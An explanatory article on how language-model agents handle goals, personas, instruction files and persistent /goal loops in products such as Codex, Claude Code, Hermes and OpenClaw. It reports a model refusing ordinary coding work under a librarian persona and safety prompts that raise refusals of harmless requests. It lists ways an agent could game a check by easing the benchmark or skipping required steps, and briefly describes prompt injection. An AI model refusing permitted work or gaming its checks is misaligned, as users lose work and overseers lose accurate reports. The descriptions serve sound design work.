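# How Language-Model Agents Structure Goals and Subtasks: Nested and Flat Designs

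## What an agent is given and what it works out for itself

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. People give every agent text that describes who it is, sets some rules and states a goal, and the agent has to work out the steps. Flat designs have one agent, one task and at most a short list of steps. Nested designs divide the goal into subgoals and those into subtasks, and sometimes a planning agent hands the parts to other agents that make their own plans. Developers have settled on very different amounts of nesting.

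### The loop

On its own, a language model can only continue a text. It cannot open a file or check whether a command worked, so the software around it has to do those things and add the results to the text.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop its standard form. At step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ, such as opening a drawer or running a search, from a fixed set A. It bases this choice on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, so the agent can use it when choosing its next action. Yao and colleagues added these free-form thoughts to a closed loop, in which results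 return to the model, that they credit to Inner Monologue, a robotics project from earlier the same year.

The loop included subgoals from the start. One of the tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a task such as examining a paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. The prompt contained worked examples whose thoughts split the goal into subgoals, noted when each was complete and picked the next. Google's PaLM-540B model solved 71% of 134 games with the best of six such prompts. It solved 45% with the best prompt that left out the thoughts, and it often failed to divide the goal or lost track of where it was.

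Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts cause the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, and finds that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affects the results. This is a good reason not to treat the difference between 71 and 45 as proof that writing out subgoals helps. The finding doesn't undermine the loop as an engineering design, which coding agents still use in 2026.

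In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows one task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The software runs the command, appends the reasoning, the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. These three additions correspond to ReAct's thought, action and observation. The cycle stops when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of another request.

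The harness is everything in that account apart from the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also uses the term for the layer that supplies a model with tools and manages its input. A tool is a function that the model can request by name. Codex has tools for running shell commands, searching the web and updating a plan, and users can add their own. The harness also contains the stopping rules, which matter because agents get stuck. Yao and colleagues often saw their agent repeat earlier thoughts and actions without finding a way out. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, in an ordinary session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model determines when it has finished. Harnesses commonly cap the number of passes in case the model doesn't stop on its own.

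The last piece is the context window, the total amount of text the model can read and write in one call. It is measured in tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text. Codex resends the entire record at every pass, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the window can fill up. The harness then performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. An agent can act only on what is in the window when it chooses its next step. This applies to its persona and goal as well as to the contents of files.

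### Four layers of text

| Layer | Who writes it | Where it sits | How long it lasts | May the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: who the agent is and how it behaves | The user, often starting from a supplied template | A file that the harness copies into the prompt | Across sessions, until someone edits the file | Depends on the product |
| Standing instructions: rules for every task | The user, a team or an employer | Instruction files, usually in the project's folder | Across sessions | It can draft them on request, and may keep notes of its own |
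| Goal: the end state to bring about | Usually the user | The user's message, or a record attached to the conversation | Until the agent reaches it, the user drops it or the budget runs out | Within limits |
| Subtasks: the pieces of work | The model | Thoughts or a plan in the context window | Until the agent revises them or the session ends | Freely |

Further down the table, the model has more control over the text and people have less, and the text tends to last for less time. The boundaries between rows are less clear in real products.

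An agent's persona and its standing instructions are easy to confuse, since both reach the model before any task does. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, keeps them in separate files, SOUL.md for identity and tone and AGENTS.md for a project's commands and conventions. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* assigns text to SOUL.md if it should follow the user everywhere and to AGENTS.md if it belongs to one project. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can reach through messaging apps, makes the same split and loads both files on the first turn of a session. The two products differ in who may rewrite the persona. Hermes leaves that to the user. The last line of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, addressed to the agent, begins "This file is yours to evolve", so the agent may edit some of the longest-lived text in the system, provided that it tells the user about any change.

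Standing instructions can form a hierarchy of their own. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the files it finds in order, from the user's general defaults down to the folder where it is working, so a rule for the payments folder comes after a rule for the whole project and overrides it. This hierarchy does not make a design nested in the sense used here, because it generates no subgoals. The rules also do not bind the agent as a permission setting does. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that Claude Code treats its instruction file as "context, not enforced configuration", so a user who wants to block an action for certain has to do it in the harness. Claude Code also writes some of its own future starting text by keeping notes of the user's corrections and preferences in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of the next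 session.

The upper layers stay fixed during a session partly to reduce cost. A provider can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays identical, which makes each pass cheaper. Hermes therefore takes a snapshot of the agent's saved notes when a session begins and does not refresh it until the next one. When a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex, where possible, adds a message at the end instead of changing the earlier text.

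The goal is usually just the user's message, so after compaction the agent retains only as much of it as the summary preserves. Codex can also store a goal separately, attached to the conversation, so that it persists until the work passes a check. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model may start such a goal and may mark it complete if the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it.

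The model mostly writes its own subtasks. In ReAct, they were mixed in with its other thoughts. In Codex, the planning tool gives them a fixed place, but the plan is still text in the context window that the model can rewrite on any pass.

### Flat, nested and deep

In a flat design, one agent holds its persona, instructions and task in a single loop, with at most one list of steps. A group of agents is also flat if its members work as equals with no planner above them. A nested design divides goals into subgoals on at least one further level, and each subgoal has its own plan, context window or agent. Depth is the number of levels between the user's goal and the actions. The depth is zero if the agent goes straight from the goal to actions, one if it uses a single to-do list, and two if the items on that list have lists of their own.

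People often use "nested" to describe either a tree of subgoals inside a single agent or a tree of agents. A tree of subgoals sits in one context window, so an agent working on the smallest subgoal can still read the top-level goal and whatever it learned on the other branches, unless compaction has removed them. In a tree of agents, one agent starts others, and each has its own window. In Claude Code, a subagent's tool calls stay out of the main agent's window, which receives only a summary. OpenClaw passes results up one level at a time, so each agent sees reports only from its direct children.

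A hierarchy of goals and a hierarchy of agents can exist without each other. A lone agent can keep an outline three levels deep. A coordinator can also direct workers without dividing the goal, for example by having five copies of a model attempt the same task and then comparing their answers. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) calls this pattern voting.

It also matters whether a programmer or the model decides how to divide a task. Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the path in code, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. An intermediate pattern uses an orchestrator, a central model that chooses the subtasks after seeing the request. A hierarchy fixed in advance is predictable but can fit the task badly. A model can create a better fit for each request, but its hierarchy can also contain errors that no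 person has reviewed.

Products differ widely in how deeply they let agents nest. In Codex, as OpenAI's *Subagents* described it in June 2026, the main session has depth zero and the default maximum depth is one, so a subagent cannot start its own subagents. OpenAI says it set this limit because deeper delegation can trigger repeated rounds of new agents, which use more tokens and time and make the run less predictable. OpenClaw's default maximum is five, according to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. OpenAI's interface for developers who build multi-agent systems has no fixed limit on depth. These settings apply only to the nesting of agents, so any agent may still keep an outline of subgoals in its own context window.

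The idea of nesting is much older than language models. Hierarchical task networks, a planning method from the 1970s, use rules written by a human expert to break a compound task into smaller ones until only directly executable steps remain. Belief-desire-intention agents, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s, separate an agent's goals from the plans it has committed to, so that it need not reconsider everything at each step.

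### A faster checkout, built twice

Suppose an online shop wants its checkout to respond faster. Its p95 latency, the time within which 95 out of 100 requests finish, is 180 milliseconds. It must fall below 120 on a fixed benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. These figures come from almost the same task, which OpenAI uses to illustrate its goal feature.

In the flat version the agent receives three pieces of text:

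- Persona: a careful backend engineer who reports briefly.
- Standing instructions: run the payment tests after every change, and ask before adding a new software dependency.
- Goal: p95 checkout latency below 120 ms on the benchmark, with the correctness tests passing.

The agent works out the rest. It runs the benchmark, finds a slow database query, fixes it, runs the benchmark again, gets 150 ms and looks for the next cause. It may write a list of steps, so the nesting depth is zero or one, and it can discard the list if the payment provider turns out to be the real bottleneck.

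In the nested version a planner first divides the goal:

- Goal: p95 checkout latency below 120 ms, with the correctness tests passing
  - Subgoal: cut database time from 90 ms to 50 ms
    - Find the slowest queries
    - Add an index to the orders table
  - Subgoal: cut waiting for outside services from 60 ms to 40 ms
    - Run the tax and fraud lookups at the same time
    - Store shipping rates instead of fetching them each time
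  - Subgoal: cut the shop's own processing from 30 ms to 25 ms
    - Profile the code that builds the order
    - Remove repeated price calculations

This hierarchy has three levels and a depth of two, because two levels stand between the goal and the actions. The branches are clear enough for different agents to work on them at once. But the user never asked for a database time of 50 ms; the planner made up that number so that the parts would total 115 ms. That total is also unreliable, because adding the 95th percentiles of the parts does not necessarily give the 95th percentile of the whole. All three branches can meet their targets while the whole checkout stays above 120 ms, so only a final run of the full benchmark can show whether the goal has been met.

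One agent can work through this outline in a single window, or the outline can be divided among a tree of ten agents: a planner at the top, three agents that each handle a subgoal, and six workers. OpenClaw's default depth allows all three tiers, while Codex's allows only the first two. In the three-tier tree, the worker that adds the index may have little more in its window than a one-sentence request from the agent above it for an index on the orders table and a query time under 10 ms. The worker sees the 120 ms figure only if both agents above it included it in their handoffs, the texts agents write to pass tasks on.

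## Persona and standing instructions

In the checkout example, the persona and the standing instructions took up one line each. Real agents start with much more text. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac desktops, reports that a freshly installed OpenClaw agent has a system prompt of more than 33,000 characters. The prompt lists 53 skills and ends with seven files on topics such as the agent's persona, its rules and its user. Experiments suggest that such text greatly affects how an agent writes and works but has little effect on how often it succeeds.

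### Where people write them

The system prompt is the text a harness puts before the conversation, and the product's maker usually writes most of it. Teams add their own rules in AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. Several coding-agent teams created the AGENTS.md format, which the Agentic AI Foundation now oversees (*mimeo*, 2026). *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories with such a file. The files in its own test averaged 641 words.

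Personal agents add persona files. Besides SOUL.md, OpenClaw has IDENTITY.md for the agent's name and emoji and USER.md for facts about the user. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the harness cuts each file off at 20,000 characters by default. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a similar assistant, keeps the persona fixed as long as the agent exists but can swap the project instructions when the agent moves to another folder.

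A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads only when it needs them. The prompt contains a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the full text, in a file called SKILL.md, when a task seems to match. This saves space in the context window, but an agent that doesn't notice that a skill applies will work without it. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), OpenClaw can share a skill among all its agents or keep it for one.

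For the online shop, the four kinds of text might look like this:

```
SYSTEM PROMPT (from the maker of the coding agent)
You are a coding agent working in the user's repository.
Read a file before you edit it. Never print passwords or keys.
```

AGENTS.md (from the shop's developers)
Run the payment tests after every change.
Store prices as whole cents. Ask before adding a dependency.

SOUL.md (from the user)
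You are a careful backend engineer. Report briefly.
Say so when you are unsure.

SKILL.md (from the shop's developers)
Name: checkout-benchmark
Description: Use when someone asks how fast the checkout is.
1. Start the staging server.
2. Run the benchmark three times.
3. Report the middle p95 figure and attach the logs.
```

Everything except the three numbered steps would be in the window from the start.

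### Personas and correct answers

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as helpful assistant, senior engineer or physicist. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this makes answers more accurate. Open models from four families answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions with each of 162 roles and with no role. No role produced a statistically significant improvement, and some lowered accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy, but methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than chance.

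Those models are old now, but later tests mostly agree with the result, though not on every model. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six OpenAI and Google models on 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, with 25 attempts at each. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably helped any model. On the other set, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, by about 9 percentage points with an engineering persona, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. When given a persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

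Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, report more favourable results for expert personas. Across 27 tasks, these helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of tasks for each of nine open models. But persona details that should be irrelevant, such as a name or a favourite colour, cut scores by up to almost 30 points. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found losses even from relevant expertise. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this explanation directly.

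An expert title seems to add no dependable knowledge. However, all of these tests use exam questions, which differ from an agent's work.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on twelve programming tasks under four conditions: no persona, a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian. Each persona was several paragraphs of biography, with no instructions about how to write code. Neither engineer persona improved correctness on either model. The models already passed 92% and 97% of the test cases without a persona, so there was little room for improvement.

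The librarian persona was meant as a control, but Opus's score fell from 0.92 to 0.67 with it. Opus included a disclaimer about not being a programmer in 55 of 60 responses and wrote no code in 12. One reply began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." GPT-5.5 wrote the code as usual, and its score barely changed. The biography contained no instruction to avoid programming, so Opus must have inferred from the character that it should refuse.

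### Tone, depth and format

Personas have much clearer effects on style. In the same experiment, the minimalist engineer persona shortened Opus's visible output by 30% and GPT-5.5's by 25%. Part of this may be because the models were simply following the biography, which mentioned that this engineer's code tends to run short.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, found a far wider spread among OpenClaw agents that posted for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four agents differed from a control agent only in their SOUL.md files. The control averaged 92 words per post or comment, an agent instructed to speak rarely averaged 9, and one written as an explainer averaged 261. Each persona had only one agent, and every session began with an instruction to act on the SOUL.md personality, which probably enlarged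 the effect.

Without such a reminder, the persona may matter less. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five Claude Code agents for 30 hours in an open-ended world after deleting SOUL.md and simplifying the system prompt. The range of activities the agents took up did not clearly change, but five agents are too few to rule out a difference.

For ordinary questions, a persona tends to make answers deeper but less clear. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions and had another model grade the answers out of five. The best method of choosing an expert role raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall average stayed at about 4.4. Roles helped a little with requests for advice, especially on medicine and psychology, and hurt with requests to explain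 a concept.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for agents. It compared real user requests that assigned a persona with copies that left the persona out. Both versions had the same constraints, such as a set number of sentences, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase, and a program checked whether responses met them. With the persona, the share of responses that met the constraints fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, and response length did not explain the drop. Depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Personas also led to more unsupported statistics and names, apparently because the answers were more elaborate.

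This result is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that expert personas improve format and tone, because the two groups measured different things. Hu and colleagues had a language model grade the answers, and it may well score an email higher for having a proper subject line and greeting. A program that checks for a forbidden word doesn't measure those features. Ji and colleagues also found that constraints on an answer's content suffered more than those on its outer structure. An agent whose output goes to another program or agent needs the kind of compliance that Ji and colleagues measured.

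### Refusals

A persona can make a model more cautious. With a "Safety Monitor" persona, the models that Hu and colleagues tested refused 70.9% of the attacks in one collection, up from 53.2%. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the models got better at recognising attacks or became more likely to refuse requests in general.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

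d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes unsafe from safe requests better, while a lower c means only that it refuses more readily. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, and a new system prompt raises these rates to 95% and 18%. Then d′ stays at about 2.6 while c falls from 0 to about −0.36, so the model refuses more unsafe requests without distinguishing them from safe ones any better.

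Something close to this happened in their experiment with 13 models. All 13 refused more readily with prompts that stressed refusal than with prompts that stressed answering, and average c was 0.30 with the former and 0.55 with the latter. The prompts had smaller effects on d′, and the direction varied from model to model. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. The evidence is limited for the three most advanced models, which answered only about 30 requests per prompt, but the results are a good reason to count refusals of harmless requests before concluding that a safety persona improves judgement.

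### How many rules a model can follow

Standing instructions accumulate because teams add a rule after each mistake and rarely delete one. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of longer instruction lists with IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500, and models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list.

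That limit has since risen considerably. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from a company that sells monitoring software for agents, repeated the test in May 2026. Newer models handled all 500 words without error, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000. Arize concludes that developers can now write long skills where they would once have split the material among several skills or subagents.

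Including a word is about the easiest rule to follow, though, and 99% of 5,000 still leaves 50 failures. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a stricter measure. Models wrote a short essay under rules about length, paragraphs, opening and closing text, and required or forbidden words. The table gives the share of essays that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
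|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Multiplying probabilities explains part of the drop. If a model obeys each rule with probability p, and failures are independent, it obeys all n rules with probability pⁿ. At 98% per rule, that probability is 82% for ten rules, 45% for forty and 20% for eighty. Vasileva found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that failures are nearly independent in text tasks. Across the 14 models she tested, compliance with a whole set was no longer reliable beyond five or six constraints.

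In Eliav's figures, compliance falls faster than multiplying per-rule rates would predict. Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules 94% of the time, which implies about 99.4% per rule and would give 77% at forty rules. The actual figure was 24%, even though most of the added rules were of the easier kind. The model seems to become less likely to follow each rule as more are added.

An agent's rules don't usually all apply at once, so a project file with 80 entries will not fail every time. For example, a rule about database changes doesn't apply while the agent edits a web page. Skills make use of this by keeping rules out of the context window until they are relevant.

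### Whether project files help coding agents

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four coding agents with and without project files on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new ones from repositories whose developers had written such a file. Agent-generated files slightly lowered success and developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on average, but neither change was statistically significant. The agent-generated files increased costs by at least 20%, and the developer-written files by up to 19%.

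The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Overviews of the repository, which many files include, did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex under three arrangements: no file, the whole AGENTS.md in every prompt, and a set of topic files that the agent could open as needed, which resembles skills. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs, respectively, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points. Khatri also found that the near misses came from poor design choices and coding errors, which no fact in the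 file would have prevented.

In one repository, a warning in AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes appeared to save Claude Code time. The agent ran the suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished in about a quarter less time with the file. This covers only five tasks, but it suggests that project files are useful for giving an agent information it would otherwise need time to discover.

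### When instructions conflict

A model receives all this text as one sequence, so developers train it to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools, such as web pages and files. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this approach to Wallace and colleagues in 2024. The ranking is partly a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants a command in a web page or document that an agent will read. The agent should treat that command as information, because text from a tool has less authority than the user's messages.

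*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule for any number of levels. If instructions from two levels conflict, the model must follow the one from the higher level. If they are compatible, it follows both. The paper uses five levels: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message and tool output.

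An agent can refuse the part of a request that conflicts with its standing instructions and still help with the rest. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to do this. If a developer at the shop asks for a summary of the settings, including the payment key, the agent should write the summary and leave out the key.

Models often fail to follow the intended order of priority among instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user message over format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations showed which instruction would prevail. Altering those activations on four of the conflicts raised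 its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

The position of an instruction has unpredictable effects on compliance, even when no instructions conflict. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. How well an agent obeys the order of precedence among instructions is a poor predictor of whether it will keep to its goal over a long run.

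The three-level order doesn't settle some cases that come up with agents. A persona and a project's rules may both be in the system prompt, where they have equal rank. A file's rank can also depend on the harness. Khatri put AGENTS.md into the system prompt for Claude Code but had to put it into the user's prompt for Codex. If an agent opens a skill with its ordinary file-reading tool, the skill's text ranks lowest, as tool output, even though the user meant it as a rule.

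The librarian case is even harder to explain, because no sentence in the persona contradicted the task. Salomon and colleagues suggest that the persona acted as a soft instruction that competed with the model's usual helpfulness, but they did not measure how either model resolved this conflict.

### Dividing the work between persona and task

For the checkout agent, "report briefly" works well in a persona. "Careful" is more doubtful, because a model can sound careful by adding caveats without running any extra tests. The rule to run the payment tests after every change is much more likely to get those tests run, because agents closely followed the commands in project files.

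The task description has to state the 120 ms target, the benchmark that measures it, the tests that must pass and any limits on what the agent may change. Calling the agent an expert doesn't replace any of these. If another program will read the result, code should check its format, especially when the prompt also contains a persona. The harness should still enforce a ban on reading payment keys.

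Nested designs involve more of these choices, because a planner may write a new persona for every subagent. Calling a subagent a database specialist probably won't make it better at databases, but giving it access to the query logs and a skill for reading them might. The title could even do harm if a slow query comes from the application code and the subagent treats that code as outside its job, much as Opus did in the librarian's role. These experiments didn't test delegated work, but a planner can easily guard against the problem by stating in the task that the subagent may look for the cause outside its specialty.

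## Goals that persist until a check is passed

An agent may stop at 150 ms even when the user has written the 120 ms target, the benchmark and the tests into the checkout task. An ordinary request covers one turn, which runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply. The agent then waits until the user types something like "keep going". Since 2025, developers have automated this step. The simplest method restarts the agent on the same prompt. Newer harnesses store the goal as a record outside the prompt and keep starting new turns until the work passes a check.

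### The Ralph loop

In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, quote its purest form, a single line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The script gives Claude Code the contents of a prompt file, waits for it to exit, and starts it again with the same file. Each run begins with a fresh context window, so the agent learns what earlier runs did from the files they left behind and doesn't depend on a summary of a long conversation. But it has to work out the current state of the task in every run.

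The script has no check, so it runs until a person stops it. The plug-in described in Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* catches a Claude Code session as it is about to end and feeds the same prompt back in, keeping the changed files and their version history. Either way, the quality of the agent's work is limited by the quality of the prompt. In HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, an early user describes getting poor output from a run and then finding that the specifications, which he hadn't really read, were badly wrong. He concluded that Ralph is probably the wrong tool for someone still exploring what to build.

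### What Codex stores

OpenAI added goals to Codex on 30 April 2026. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) described the feature as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The feature left experimental status on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026).

A user types `/goal` and then the objective. Codex saves this in a database that holds at most one goal for each thread, meaning one conversation together with its tool calls. patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*, lists the fields. For the checkout, the main ones might contain:

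```
thread:        checkout-speed
objective:     p95 below 120 ms on the benchmark, tests passing
status:        active
token budget:  200,000
tokens used:   61,500
time used:     1,140 seconds
```

luna-shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, explains why a line in the prompt would not do. The harness could lose it when the context changes or the program restarts, and it has no place for a running total of tokens. A goal stored for all threads at once could leak into unrelated work. A record attached to one thread avoids both problems. Compaction doesn't shorten it either, so Codex can put the user's exact wording back into the context window at the start of each automatic turn, and the model can look it up with a tool in between.

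OpenAI gives a goal four statuses: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. The last exists so that running out of tokens doesn't count as success. If the checkout is at 130 ms when the budget runs out, the harness marks the goal budget-limited and prompts the model to start nothing new, summarise its progress and name the next step. In a later reading of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke found two more statuses, one for limits on the user's overall usage and one for blocked goals.

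### From one turn to the next

Suppose Codex fixes the slow database query, measures 150 ms and ends its turn. The following steps then take place:

1. The harness adds the tokens and time that the turn used to the record.
2. It checks that the goal is still active and within budget, that the thread is idle and that no message from the user is waiting. It also stops here if Codex is in plan mode, in which the agent proposes work without carrying it out.
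3. It starts a new turn with a continuation prompt, which restates the whole objective and gives the tokens used and remaining.
4. The model compares the objective with the evidence. The continuation prompt tells it to treat completion as unproven, list the concrete requirements and check each one against things like benchmark output, test results and changed files.
5. The model finds that 150 ms misses the target and goes on working. If every requirement held, it would call a tool that marks the goal complete.

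When the new turn ends, the harness returns to step 1. The user can redirect the agent between turns because a waiting message takes priority in step 2. An interruption pauses the goal.

An agent could pass the checks in step 2 indefinitely while only describing what it will do next. To prevent this, if an automatic turn makes no tool calls, Codex withholds the next one until something else happens, such as a new message from the user. This rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps rerunning the same failing experiment, because each rerun involves a tool call. In that case, Codex has to rely on the optional token budget or on the model detecting that it is stuck.

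A model that can't finish a task may treat what it has done so far as the real task, so the continuation prompt includes an instruction not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task". The prompt also labels the objective as data from the user, so that storing a goal doesn't give it more authority than an ordinary request.

The model can change a goal's status only to "complete" or, in the version 60ke examined, to "blocked". It is prompted to mark a goal blocked only after the same obstacle has come up in three consecutive turns, so that it doesn't stop at the first difficulty. Because the model also checks its own work, wrongly marking a goal complete would end the loop.

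### The six parts of a goal

According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of a goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, so leaving something out affects both what the agent tries and when it stops. OpenAI recommends that a goal have six parts, which are shown in the table for the checkout.

| Part | Checkout contract | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | p95 checkout latency is below 120 ms | The agent speeds up one query and reports an improvement |
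| Verification | The middle result of three runs of the checkout benchmark | It times a few requests by hand and picks a good figure |
| Constraints | All correctness tests still pass | It reaches 110 ms by skipping the fraud lookup |
| Boundaries | Edit only the checkout service; read the benchmark and tests but don't change them | It makes the benchmark easier |
| Iteration policy | After each attempt, record the change, the new figure and the next idea to try | It repeats an idea that failed before the last compaction |
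| Stopping when blocked | If the benchmark won't run or no sound idea remains, stop and report the attempts, the evidence and what input is needed | It spends the rest of the budget on guesses |

OpenAI's own contract for this task is very similar, but it lists the benchmark's fixtures and the related tests among the things Codex may use, without specifying whether Codex may edit them. Forbidding edits is safer because the verdict depends on those files.

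If the goal were only "Improve checkout performance", an agent that got from 180 ms to 170 ms could truthfully declare it complete. It could also carry on forever, because further improvement is always possible. The audit in step 4 wouldn't help, since the goal includes no figure to compare with the benchmark. Under the full contract, the goal is unfinished at 150 ms, and also at 115 ms if a test is failing.

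The scope of a goal also affects whether it works. OpenAI points out that "fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault lies in a component the checkout depends on, while "improve the whole system" leaves nothing to audit. Ideally, the check exists before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* gives the example of porting Rich, a Python library, to Rust. The new version had to pass the original unit tests, so the agent did not choose the standard for its own work.

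Some goals have no test that the agent can be sure of passing. OpenAI used Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about training neural networks to hedge investments. The goal was to produce the strongest reproduction possible from the available materials, with a report separating what Codex reproduced, what it approximated and what remained blocked. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations and trained new models for the main experiments. It could not replay the original experiments exactly, because the paper doesn't supply the random seeds, the generated training data or the saved models. Codex could still complete its goal honestly, whereas if the goal had been "reproduce the paper", it would have had to either fail or overclaim.

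### The completion contract in Hermes

Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* credits Codex for the design of a similar feature in the Hermes agent. A Hermes goal can carry a completion contract with five optional fields: outcome, verification, constraints, boundaries and a condition for stopping to ask the user. OpenAI's list has the same items plus an iteration policy. The user can fill in the fields or have a model draft them from a one-sentence goal. Nous Research says the contract addresses the most common failure of its goal loop, in which a vague goal makes the agent stop too early or continue endlessly.

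Hermes gives the decision to a second model, called the judge. After each turn, the judge reads the goal and about the last 4 kilobytes of the agent's final response, then returns one of four verdicts: done, continue, blocked or wait. "Wait" is for when something like a long build is still running. If the goal has a contract, the judge should accept "done" only if the response includes concrete evidence, such as test output. If the judge fails, Hermes carries on. By default, Hermes pauses the goal after 20 automatic turns.

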